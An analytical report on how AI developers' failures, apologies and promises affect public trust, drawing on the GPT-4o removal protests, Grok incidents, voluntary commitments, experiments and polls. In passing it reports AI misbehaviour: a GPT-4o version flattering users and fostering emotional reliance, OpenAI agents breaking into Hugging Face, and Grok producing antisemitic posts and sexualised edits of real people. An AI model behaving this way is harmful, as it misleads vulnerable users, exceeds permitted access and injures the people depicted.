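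### When people object to the withdrawal

A developer can also withdraw a feature without replacing it. In February 2024, Google paused its chatbot Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It began restoring the feature in August 2024, initially for some paying subscribers.

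The pause hurt Google more than a quick return to an older version would have, because its product lacked an advertised feature for six months. During that time, even users who wanted harmless pictures of people couldn't generate them or see whether Google had fixed the fault.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was itself a failure that the company had to repair. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored the model for Plus subscribers. According to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*, Altman admitted that removing older models so abruptly had been "a mistake". VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman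 soon made GPT-4o available by default on every paid plan and pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 per cent described depending on it, often for work. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. Others were angry that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

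These users wanted GPT-4o back rather than a reason for its replacement, so an explanation of GPT-5's technical merits would have done little for them. Restoring GPT-4o met that demand, although Altman said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from the #keep4o protest, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 15.3 per cent were mainly about how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether users could trust it. This was the largest theme, narrowly ahead of people's experiences with GPT-4o (14.9 per cent). Only 2.3 per cent were mainly about switching to alternatives. The posts came from 6,270 protesting accounts, so they show what committed critics cared about but don't measure how much trust OpenAI had lost among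 its users generally.

In September 2025, while GPT-4o was still available, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This became a grievance because, to users who had just won GPT-4o back, it could look as if OpenAI was taking the model away again less openly. OpenAI may still have been trying to protect vulnerable people.

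On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model the previous summer because some paying users needed more time to adapt and preferred its style. Wu found that users posted even more than they had in August, although this time they had 15 days' notice. Advance notice may help people move their work to another model, but it can't make up for losing one they are attached to.

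OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If that percentage included people on the free plan, it understated the model's popularity among those who could choose it. Even so small a share is a lot of people, since 0.1 per cent of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025 would be 500,000.

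GPT-4o's return also shows that restoring trust can conflict with improving safety. OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o for flattering people, and it said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. If OpenAI was right, the users most upset by the removal may have included some of those most at risk from the model. Bringing GPT-4o back could restore their trust in OpenAI while exposing them to the same risk again.

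### Why a good explanation can mislead

A careless developer can write an explanation that sounds as convincing as a careful developer's. Outsiders usually can't tell the two explanations apart, because only the company holds the training records, test results and internal messages needed to check them. The same is true of OpenAI's technical report on its agents' breach of Hugging Face. An outside auditor with access to the records could check such an account, but ordinary readers mostly have to judge it by how frank and knowledgeable it seems.

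This gives developers a reason to disclose less. Suppose two developers each ignored a warning from their testers. One publishes the full story, while the other says only that an update had unintended effects. Readers can accuse the first of negligence but have nothing specific to hold against the second. If they punish the first more, other developers will learn to be vague. Readers could reduce the problem by treating a vague explanation as a bad sign in itself, as some did with OpenAI's first post about sycophancy.

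A detailed explanation doesn't prove that a company is being honest, because the company can describe a reward signal at length and leave out the meeting at which someone argued for delay. Most readers would learn more from facts such as who knew about the problem and when, how many people it affected, and whether other models could have the same fault.

A rollback can stop the harm but make an explanation harder to check, because outsiders lose access to the faulty model. Once OpenAI had restored the earlier GPT-4o, people could no longer test the sycophantic version in ChatGPT to see how it behaved or whether the company's account was plausible. They had only the conversations that users had saved. A developer that wanted outsiders to test its explanation could withdraw the faulty model from the public but keep it available to independent researchers.

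## Promises to do better, and what happens when they are broken

People have to decide whether to believe a developer's promise to correct a failure before they can check whether it was kept. A kept promise is evidence that the developer's word is reliable. If the promise is broken, people can blame the developer for both a new failure and a false statement.

### A promise from a partner who had cheated

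Schweitzer and colleagues used their trust game to measure how much a promise adds to the effect of good behaviour on trust. The 262 participants, nearly all aged between 19 and 22, played seven rounds with what they thought was a real partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the rest. Before round three, some participants received a handwritten note from the partner promising to return $9 every time, including the last round. Others received an apology, both messages or neither.

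Half of the participants had also received notes from their partner before rounds one and two. In the first, the partner promised to return $12, and in the second, to "really" do so this time. Both promises were lies, and these participants had seen both broken by round three.

The table shows how much the promise and the lies changed the proportion of participants who passed the money, in percentage points.

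| Round | Effect of promise, no earlier lies | Effect of lies, no later message | Effect of promise after lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +58 | 0 | +7 |
| 4 | +35 | −15 | +12 |
| 5 | +15 | −30 | +11 |
| 6 | +7 | −36 | +10 |

These figures come from a statistical model whose estimates were within about six points of participants' actual choices. The figures for a promise after lies combine two of those estimates.

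When the partner had not lied, the promise made people far more willing to pass the money in round three, even though they had seen only bad behaviour so far. By round six, the promise's effect was small enough to be due to chance. Participants who had received no promise had by then seen the partner return $9 three times, so they had other evidence that the partner could be trusted. The promise made trust recover faster, but not more fully. An apology alone made no significant difference in any of these rounds.

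The 58-point gain may be a little too high. The group that later received the promise was already passing the money 13 points more often in round two, so it may have contained more trusting people.

After the lies, the same promise gained only about 7 points in round three. Participants who received the promise then saw the partner keep it five times, whether or not the partner had lied earlier. At the end of the game, those who had been lied to rated the partner 2.65 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.77 for those who had not.

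Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, but "never" is an extrapolation. They assume that trust rises along a curve that levels off, and the "long-term" loss of 37 points is the gap between the levels that two such curves would reach if the game went on forever. Participants had seen only four rounds of good behaviour when they made their last choice, and many more rounds might have closed the gap.

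On average across the groups, the lies would have earned the partner about $7 more over the first two rounds, because more people passed the money, and then cost the partner about $10 over the next four. A partner who expected to play only four rounds would have come out ahead. Companies face a similar temptation when a promise calms people immediately and the consequences of breaking it come much later.

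The game also made trust easier to recover than it would be in most markets, because even participants who kept their money learned what their partner would have returned. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription after the developer breaks a promise may never find out whether it kept the next one.

### Apologies to late Uber passengers

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of apologies and promises on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had arrived late. Three of the four authors worked for Uber during the research, but nobody reviewed their manuscript before its release.

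In one theory of what an apology can reveal, a customer doesn't know whether a firm is good or bad, and a late ride is weak evidence because traffic delays good firms too. If apologising costs nothing, bad firms will apologise as readily as good ones, so an apology doesn't help the customer tell them apart. An apology that costs money can help, because a good firm expects to keep its customers longer and so has more to gain from spending money on them.

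A promise can be informative without any payment if customers punish the firm for breaking it. Suppose customers stay with a firm that promises to improve, but leave immediately if it is late again. A good firm can accept those terms because it is rarely late. A bad firm does better to promise nothing and let customers judge its record. But the threat that makes the promise believable can also leave a firm that breaks it worse off than if it had never made one.

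The experiment ran in six of Uber's largest markets in 2017. It included riders whose trips were among the latest 5 per cent in their city, usually arriving 10 to 15 minutes after Uber's original estimate. An hour later, Uber sent them one of three apologies or no apology, with or without a $5 coupon. In one apology, Uber only acknowledged the delay. In another, it accepted that the bad estimate was its fault. In the third, it said it was "working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on". The researchers then tracked each rider's spending for 84 days, subtracting the value of any coupons.

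Riders who received only a coupon spent about 1.5 per cent more in the first week than those who received nothing. A coupon with the simplest apology did equally well, while apologies without a coupon made no significant difference. Over 56 days, riders who received the promise without a coupon spent about 1.6 per cent less than those who received nothing.

Adding the promise also seems to have cancelled the coupon's benefit. After 84 days, riders who received both had spent 0.6 per cent less than those who received nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

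In the published version, *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2022), Halperin and colleagues say that an apology that promises improvement can be worse than no apology. The 2019 figures support this only weakly. The 1.6 per cent loss was barely significant, and spending also drifted down after the other apologies without coupons. But people opened only about 30 per cent of the emails, so if the promise affected only those who opened it, their spending would have fallen by about 5 per cent.

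In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated that a very late trip reduced a rider's later spending by 5 to 10 per cent. Even the coupon, which raised spending by 1.5 per cent, recovered only 15 to 30 per cent of that loss.

The researchers also tested repeated apologies on riders from the group that had received the promise. After a second late trip, another apology with a coupon made no significant difference. After a third, riders who received a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who had also had three late trips but had received only two.

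Halperin and colleagues attribute this to broken promises, since each apology leads customers to expect better service and the next late trip disappoints them. That may be right, but a third apology without a coupon had no significant effect, even though the same promise had been broken. Perhaps the third coupon looked like an attempt to buy customers off, or perhaps the group without coupons was too small to reveal the harm.

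It is also hard to say whether the coupons restored trust or merely made rides cheaper. A $5 coupon that Uber sent at a random time did significantly worse than one sent after a late trip, which suggests that customers valued the late-trip coupon partly as compensation. The comparison is imperfect because the two offers had different terms. But Halperin and colleagues also cite an experiment at Via, another ride-sharing company, in which a coupon raised spending when sent after a bad ride but not when sent at a random time, and an apology alone had no significant effect.

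Uber passengers can easily check whether the company kept a promise about arrival times, but AI users can rarely check whether a developer kept one about testing. Breaking a promise may therefore hurt an AI developer less than it hurt Uber.

### When the first response also fails

Promises look more effective when researchers ask people about trust than when they measure spending. Basso and Pizzutti (2016), in *Trust Recovery Following a Double Deviation*, studied what companies can do after failing a customer twice. The second failure in their experiments was a badly handled complaint rather than a broken promise, but the two are similar because the company has already had a chance to put things right.

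In the first experiment, 104 students named a hotel they had stayed at and rated their trust in it. A week later, they imagined arriving there at 3 p.m. and learning that their room would not be ready until 5 p.m. Half of them also imagined complaining to a clerk, who did nothing. Trust fell by 2.64 points on a 7-point scale after the delay alone and by 3.24 points after the delay and the failed complaint.

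The manager then either apologised or promised that it would not happen again. Among those who had complained, the apology restored 1.54 points of trust and the promise 2.11. Among the others, neither response made a significant difference. The students who had complained, whom the hotel had failed twice, ended up trusting it more than the others did. This may be because the manager telephoned them after their stay, which may have seemed more considerate than speaking to the others at the front desk. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 130 people and an internet provider, promises and apologies also worked after one failure, and people who had suffered only one failure ended up with more trust than those who had suffered two.

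Another experiment compared several letters that a hotel might send after both failures. The 132 participants, who worked in retail, rated their trust at 4.55 after a promise, 4.11 after an apology and 3.19 after an offer of half-price accommodation. They rated it at 3.15 when the letter only acknowledged the problem and announced a new telephone number, so the discount made almost no difference. A certificate of quality management did no better.

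Uber's customers responded to money and largely ignored words, whereas these participants did the opposite. This may be mainly because a discount gives someone a reason to buy again without changing their opinion of the company. Halperin and colleagues cite a similar result from an auction website, where an apology alone did more than money to improve customers' ratings of a seller. Raising a rating doesn't require customers to spend more money, as taking another ride does.

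Basso and Pizzutti's final experiment varied the cause of the second failure. Some of the 163 business students read that a hotel had not made a booking because its clerk did not know how, while others read that it had given the room to people without reservations to keep the hotel full. The table shows their trust in the hotel on a scale up to 7.

| Cause | Promise | Apology | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
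| Clerk lacked skill | 5.17 | 3.33 | 2.65 |
| Hotel gave the room away | 4.18 | 4.45 | 2.96 |

The apology worked better after the breach of integrity, and the promise after the failure of competence. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that apologies suited accusations of incompetence and denials suited accusations of dishonesty. But the job candidate's apology in their experiment included a promise not to repeat the mistake. If that promise accounted for most of the apology's effect, the two results for competence agree.

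The results for integrity come from different comparisons. Basso and Pizzutti did not test denials, so their experiment can't show whether an apology would have worked better than a denial. The hotel's manager had also already admitted what happened, so an apology confirmed nothing new, whereas the job candidate's apology confirmed an unproven accusation. When Kim and colleagues told students that the candidate had in fact been dishonest, the students were more willing to hire her if she had apologised.

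Along with the promise, the hotel manager said that the hotel had changed its procedures. This resembles the update announcement that worked better than a promise alone in Pareek and colleagues' experiment. People may be responding to the claim that the company has already acted. Basso and Pizzutti warn that a promise is deceptive if the company has not fixed the underlying problem.

### Robots that keep making mistakes

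In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) had 100 people check boxes that a robot picked in a virtual warehouse. The robot chose the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten attempts. After each mistake, it apologised, denied fault, gave an explanation, promised to "do better next time and get the right box", or stayed silent.

The robot picked the right box the next time, and usually the time after that, before making the same mistake again. On a literal reading, it had kept every promise, but most people would probably take the promise to mean that it had solved the problem. AI developers' promises often leave it just as unclear how long an improvement should last.

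Whether participants liked the idea of working with robots affected how well promises worked more than it affected the other responses. A developer's promises may likewise work best on people who already like its products.

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a later experiment in which no response fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after repeated mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst. The first three restored perceived benevolence (the belief that the robot meant well), but not perceived ability or integrity.

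*Robot* (2023), the University of Michigan School of Information's summary of the study, reports 240 participants and quotes Robert as suggesting that there may be a limit to when trust can be fully restored. The experiment does not show that the limit is three mistakes. Webb and colleagues point out that the mistakes may have come too quickly for trust to recover in between. People might have responded better to the third mistake if the robot had worked perfectly for a month after the second.

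Other research suggests people can lose patience sooner. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants did construction-style tasks with a robot and became less willing to give it further work after as few as two errors. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct its mistake than about its apology. Optimistic participants excused a single error and were largely indifferent to apologies.

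None of this separates the harm of a broken promise from the harm of another mistake, though an experiment by Nesset and colleagues comes closer. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trust in that experiment fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it had used simpler ways to repair trust.

### How quickly belief runs out

Bayes' rule can show why a second broken promise makes a third so hard to believe. The numbers below are invented. Suppose an observer starts out 70 per cent sure that a firm is reliable, and thinks that reliable firms break 10 per cent of their promises and unreliable firms 60 per cent. After one broken promise, the observer's belief that the firm is reliable becomes:

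(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

After a second, it becomes:

(0.28 × 0.1) / (0.28 × 0.1 + 0.72 × 0.6) = 0.028 / 0.46 ≈ 0.06

The observer can also calculate the chance that the firm will keep its next promise by averaging over both possibilities. At the start, that chance is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

| Record so far | Belief that the firm is reliable | Chance it keeps the next promise |
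|---|---|---|
| No broken promises | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| One broken promise | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Two broken promises | 0.06 | 0.43 |

After two broken promises, the observer thinks the firm is more likely than not to break the next one. The firm can recover, because each kept promise is evidence in its favour. To bring the observer's belief back to at least 0.7, it would need to keep three promises in a row after one breach and five after two.

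These calculations assume that every promise is equally hard to keep, but a firm can choose easy ones. If reliable firms would publish a promised document 99 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 95 per cent, publishing it would raise the observer's belief that the firm is reliable only from 0.28 to about 0.29. The observer would learn much more from whether a firm keeps a difficult promise.

The calculations also assume that the observer can recognise a broken promise and that each breach is separate evidence. If one hidden fault causes two failures, the second is weaker evidence about the firm's reliability than the calculations assume. But if the firm had promised to fix that fault, its return breaks the promise.

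### xAI's promises about Grok

xAI has apologised or promised changes after several of Grok's failures, so outsiders can compare its words with what happened next.

| Failure | What xAI or X said they had done or would do | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Publish Grok's instructions, stop staff changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team | xAI published the instructions, but Grok posted antisemitic messages in July |
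| July 2025: Grok praised Hitler | Removed old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new instructions | In November, Grok repeated a Holocaust denial claim in French |
| January 2026: Grok undressed real people in photographs | Restricted image generation, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images in later tests |

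In May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed an employee for instructing Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, xAI made fairly specific promises, and it soon kept the easiest one by publishing Grok's instructions.

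The instructions xAI had promised to publish proved useful in July, when outsiders could see that the company had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. However, xAI attributed the antisemitic posts to old code in another part of the system, which the published instructions did not reveal.

xAI said that the faulty update had been active for 16 hours. This raises doubts about the 24-hour monitoring team. The team may not have existed yet, it may have missed the posts, or it may have lacked the authority to act quickly. Outsiders can't tell which. Nor do they know whether the update had gone through the review that xAI had promised in May. If it had, xAI kept that promise but the review failed to prevent the harm.

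In January, Grok edited photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in revealing clothing or sexualised poses. In an early reply to a user, Grok's own account admitted "lapses in safeguards" and mentioned urgent fixes. Because the chatbot wrote the reply, it was unclear whether the company had promised anything. X, the social network that xAI owned, first limited the feature to paying users, then announced that it had blocked such edits for everyone. By then, regulators in several countries were investigating.

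The January failure did not strictly break the promises of May or July, because neither concerned images. A reasonable person might therefore count only the monitoring failure in July as a breach, which would reduce their belief in the firm's reliability to 0.28 in the illustration above. Another could take xAI to have promised to catch serious problems early and count January too, which would reduce their belief to 0.06.

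xAI's clearest broken promise attracted much less attention. In February 2025, it published a draft of its policy for managing severe risks and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the policy in August. Anyone with a calendar could confirm the breach, but a late document harmed nobody directly, and most of Grok's users had probably never heard of it.

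### What 16 companies promised the White House

The best systematic evidence about developers' promises comes from commitments they made before any particular failure. In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and research, and Apple joined them in 2024. xAI was not among these 16 companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done.

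The researchers divided the commitments into 30 requirements, such as testing a model with outside experts or offering rewards to people who report faults. They gave each company one point for every requirement that its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest at 13 per cent, and the average was 53.

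A score of 53 per cent reflects what companies made public, so it does not show that they broke nearly half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company could have kept the others without telling anyone. This matters most for the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, but a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Wang and colleagues still think most companies could disclose more without helping thieves, because for each security requirement at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

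High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92 per cent on helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, but half of them received the points because they did not develop models that produce either, so the commitment did not apply to them.

Some commitments were too vague to judge with confidence. For example, companies had agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams, without specifying what powers or resources those teams should have. Two researchers scored every company separately and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, partly because of the wording. If people who studied the documents closely disagreed this often, ordinary users have little chance of judging whether a company has kept its word.

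The commitments also covered only future models more powerful than a specified standard. For the first companies to sign, the standard was the most powerful model then available, and for the second group, it was the company's own best model. A company could therefore release a weaker but still harmful model without breaking its promise.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. The study did not score what companies were doing before they signed, so it can't show how much any of them changed because of its promise.

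### Vague, conditional and withdrawn promises

A vague promise protects a company from being accused of breaking its word, but gives people little reason to trust the company. For example, Google had committed to publish safety information about major new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one some weeks later. Critics saw this as a broken promise because the public could already use the model. Google described the release as experimental, so its defence depended on what counts as a full release.

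In the Bayesian illustration, a broken promise lowers the observer's trust because unreliable firms break promises six times as often as reliable ones. If a promise is so vague that both kinds of firm can claim to have kept it whatever they do, the observer learns nothing from the claim. A company that has made only vague promises could therefore have broken none of them and still deserve no extra trust.

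In a conditional promise, the company states in advance when the promise might not apply. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

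OpenAI could relax its safeguards under those conditions without breaking this promise. The exception is defensible, because one company's caution may achieve little if a rival has already released something equally dangerous. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions apply, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. People who trust the policy are therefore trusting OpenAI's judgment about its competitors as well as its willingness to follow its own rules.

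A company can also withdraw a promise openly before breaking it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one, arguing that the world could become less safe if it paused while less careful developers carried on. It promised to publish regular reports on risk, and it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

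Announcing the change was more honest than leaving the old policy on Anthropic's website and quietly ignoring it. The announcement also gave employees, customers and governments a chance to object. A company sometimes should break a promise if it learns that keeping it would cause harm. If Anthropic was right about the effects of pausing when others did not, the original commitment was a mistake.

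However, people had valued the commitment because Anthropic was supposed to keep it even when competition made that difficult, and competition was foreseeable in 2023. Someone who had relied on the promise could accept that Anthropic had been candid and still doubt that it would keep its next commitment under similar pressure. Without a penalty for withdrawing, the company bears few of the consequences when it changes its mind.

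A developer that openly weakens a safety promise may also seem less benevolent, as the partner in Kox and colleagues' patrols did after admitting it had deliberately taken a risk.

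## What surveys and usage show after real incidents

Outside the laboratory, many people never hear about a company's failure or its response. Opinion polls and usage figures show what happens to public trust, but they often seem to contradict each other.

### How far people trust AI companies and their leaders

In a survey published in August 2026, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", and named nine executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69 per cent didn't trust Sam Altman of OpenAI and 70 per cent didn't trust Elon Musk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35 per cent trusted him. More than three in four didn't trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International,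 2026).

Amodei's poor score may mostly reflect how few people know who he is. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 19 per cent trusted Alex Karp of Palantir and 81 per cent did not, so the survey seems not to have offered a "don't know" option. Someone who has never heard of Amodei could truthfully answer that they don't trust him without having lost any trust in him.

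Polls that let respondents say they are unfamiliar with someone produce very different results. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), a report by the polling group Navigator Research, covers a poll from 1–5 October 2026 that asked Americans whether they viewed various AI leaders favourably. It found that 83 per cent were unfamiliar with Amodei and only 12 per cent viewed him unfavourably. For Altman, the figures were 65 and 22 per cent. Navigator surveyed adults of all ages and did not ask about trust, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

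On 13 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" The question groups all the leaders together, so the answers can't show whether people trust one developer less than another.

Morning Consult, another polling company, asks people about individual brands every day. Respondents say whether they trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", or that they have no opinion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the US results for March and April 2026. In the table, net trust is the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it.

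| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| Perplexity | 20% | 12% | 68% | −5.4 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 |

More people trusted OpenAI than distrusted it, though the survey of young adults might suggest otherwise. But Americans have a low opinion of how AI companies handle failures. In a separate Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026, only 13 per cent agreed that the companies respond quickly when their products cause harm, and 12 per cent agreed that their leaders are generally credible. However, only 28 per cent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies.

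Trust also varies widely between countries. Morning Consult's net trust score for ChatGPT was 80.4 in Nigeria, 72.5 in India, 18.0 in the United States and 11.2 in the United Kingdom. Over the year to April 2026, the score rose by 4.6 points in the UK and fell by 1.4 in the US. People in both countries were using the same company's product, with much the same history of failures, so something else must account for part of the difference.

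Britons seem to trust ChatGPT on balance but dislike the AI industry. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most have negative opinions of AI firms, though they think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five aren't fans of the AI giants.

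### Before and after the Hugging Face breach

Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that by 24 July 2026, OpenAI faced growing calls to say more about how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Measuring the effect on trust in OpenAI would require polls that asked the same question about the company shortly before and after the news, but no pollster seems to have published any. Morning Consult's published series ends in April, and the CNBC survey has no earlier reading for comparison.

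A survey published after an incident may have been conducted before it. In August 2026, the Pew Research Center reported that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Tangermann (2026) notes in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* that Pew interviewed its 3,488 respondents in June, so their answers were not a reaction to the breach.

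Other polls came at the right time but asked about other attitudes to AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly. It covers trust in political parties to handle AI, but not trust in AI companies.

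YouGov asked about AI's effects on society in almost the same words before and after the breach. In spring 2026, 31 per cent of the 1,099 Americans it surveyed expected the effects to be positive and 46 per cent negative. It asked again on 5 November, in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). The question concerns AI as a whole, so someone could easily think worse of OpenAI without changing their answer.

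Navigator's figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison for two groups, though again only of views on AI in general. They show net favourability, the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one.

| Group | December 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Men aged 55 and over | +10 | −10 | +12 |

Any damage the July breach did to these groups' opinion of AI had disappeared by October. However, Navigator singled out these groups because they liked AI more than average in October, so their results may overstate the recovery. Among all adults, net favourability rose from −9 in September to +1 in October.

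That is a large change for one month, and no company's apology obviously explains it. In September, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. President Trump then held a summit with technology companies and argued that they should regulate themselves. His support might explain why Republicans became more favorable toward AI, but Navigator did not test this.

### What earlier failures did to trust in brands

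In Morning Consult's survey series, average net trust in ten AI brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. During the rise, OpenAI released and withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, Grok praised Hitler, and users protested against the removal of GPT-4o. These failures did not stop the rise, though they may have slowed it.

xAI lost more net trust than any other brand over the year to April 2026, which is what one would expect after Grok's repeated failures. But Perplexity, an AI search company, lost almost as much without a scandal of comparable notoriety. Some of xAI's loss might therefore have happened anyway.

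OpenAI's fall of 2.2 points could be due to chance. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. To be clearly larger than sampling error, a change in OpenAI's net trust would have to exceed about 2.9 points with 5,000 interviews in each April, or about 7.7 points with 700. Anthropic's gain of 1.4 points is also too small to interpret, so the figures can't show whether weakening its pause commitment in February 2026 reduced trust in the company.

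### Why people use products they don't trust

Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who say they use AI chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026, and kept rising after trust began to fall. Navigator found that 56 per cent used AI weekly in October 2026, up seven points from December. According to AP-NORC (2026), daily chatbot use rose from 6 per cent in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure comes from 1,036 interviews conducted between 29 July and 10 August (*State of the Facts 2026*, 2026), after the first news of the breach.

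By contrast, one good survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the share of Americans using AI almost every day fell from 22 per cent in February and March to 16 per cent in June and July. The fall was steepest among people under 30, from 25 to 14 per cent. The summer holidays may explain part of that, but near-daily use fell in every age group.

None of these surveys counts a single company's customers. The closest evidence on switching is YouGov's tracking of brand preferences from 1 February to 31 July 2026. Agile Brand Guide's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was still ahead, though Gemini was gaining. People may have moved to Gemini because it improved, or because it comes with Google products they already use.

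Cancellations in the weeks after a failure would be better evidence, but developers have little reason to publish them. Revenue can hide cancellations, because a developer that loses 5 per cent of its subscribers after a scandal and signs up 10 per cent more for unrelated reasons will report growth. Revenue also includes sales to businesses, which may hardly depend on public opinion.

Some people use AI despite distrusting it, so distrust and use can't be rising together only because different people are responsible for each. In a YouGov poll from February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and 58 per cent trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21 per cent must be in both groups. Navigator found that 35 per cent of people with an unfavourable view of AI used it.

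Many of these people probably just find it useful. In Morning Consult's May survey, the positive statement about AI companies that drew the most agreement, at 31 per cent, was that they make information easier to access. Users may also think they can protect themselves from a bad answer. Americans trusted themselves to use AI responsibly (a net score of +16) much more than they trusted AI companies to (−14).

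Using a chatbot requires hardly any trust for many tasks. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans used AI for research, but only 21 per cent trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. A student who checks every reference a chatbot supplies is not very vulnerable to its mistakes, though she is still vulnerable to the developer, which holds her conversations.

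Some people use AI tools that their employers chose. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows daily use of AI at work rising from 15 to 23 per cent between April and November 2025. People who choose for themselves may stay with a developer after a failure out of habit, or because they expect its rivals to be no better. Someone who cares mainly about privacy gains little by switching to another company that also stores conversations.

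### Why a change in the polls is hard to attribute

Many things besides failures affect people's opinions of AI companies. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, a worry that a better apology from OpenAI would not address.

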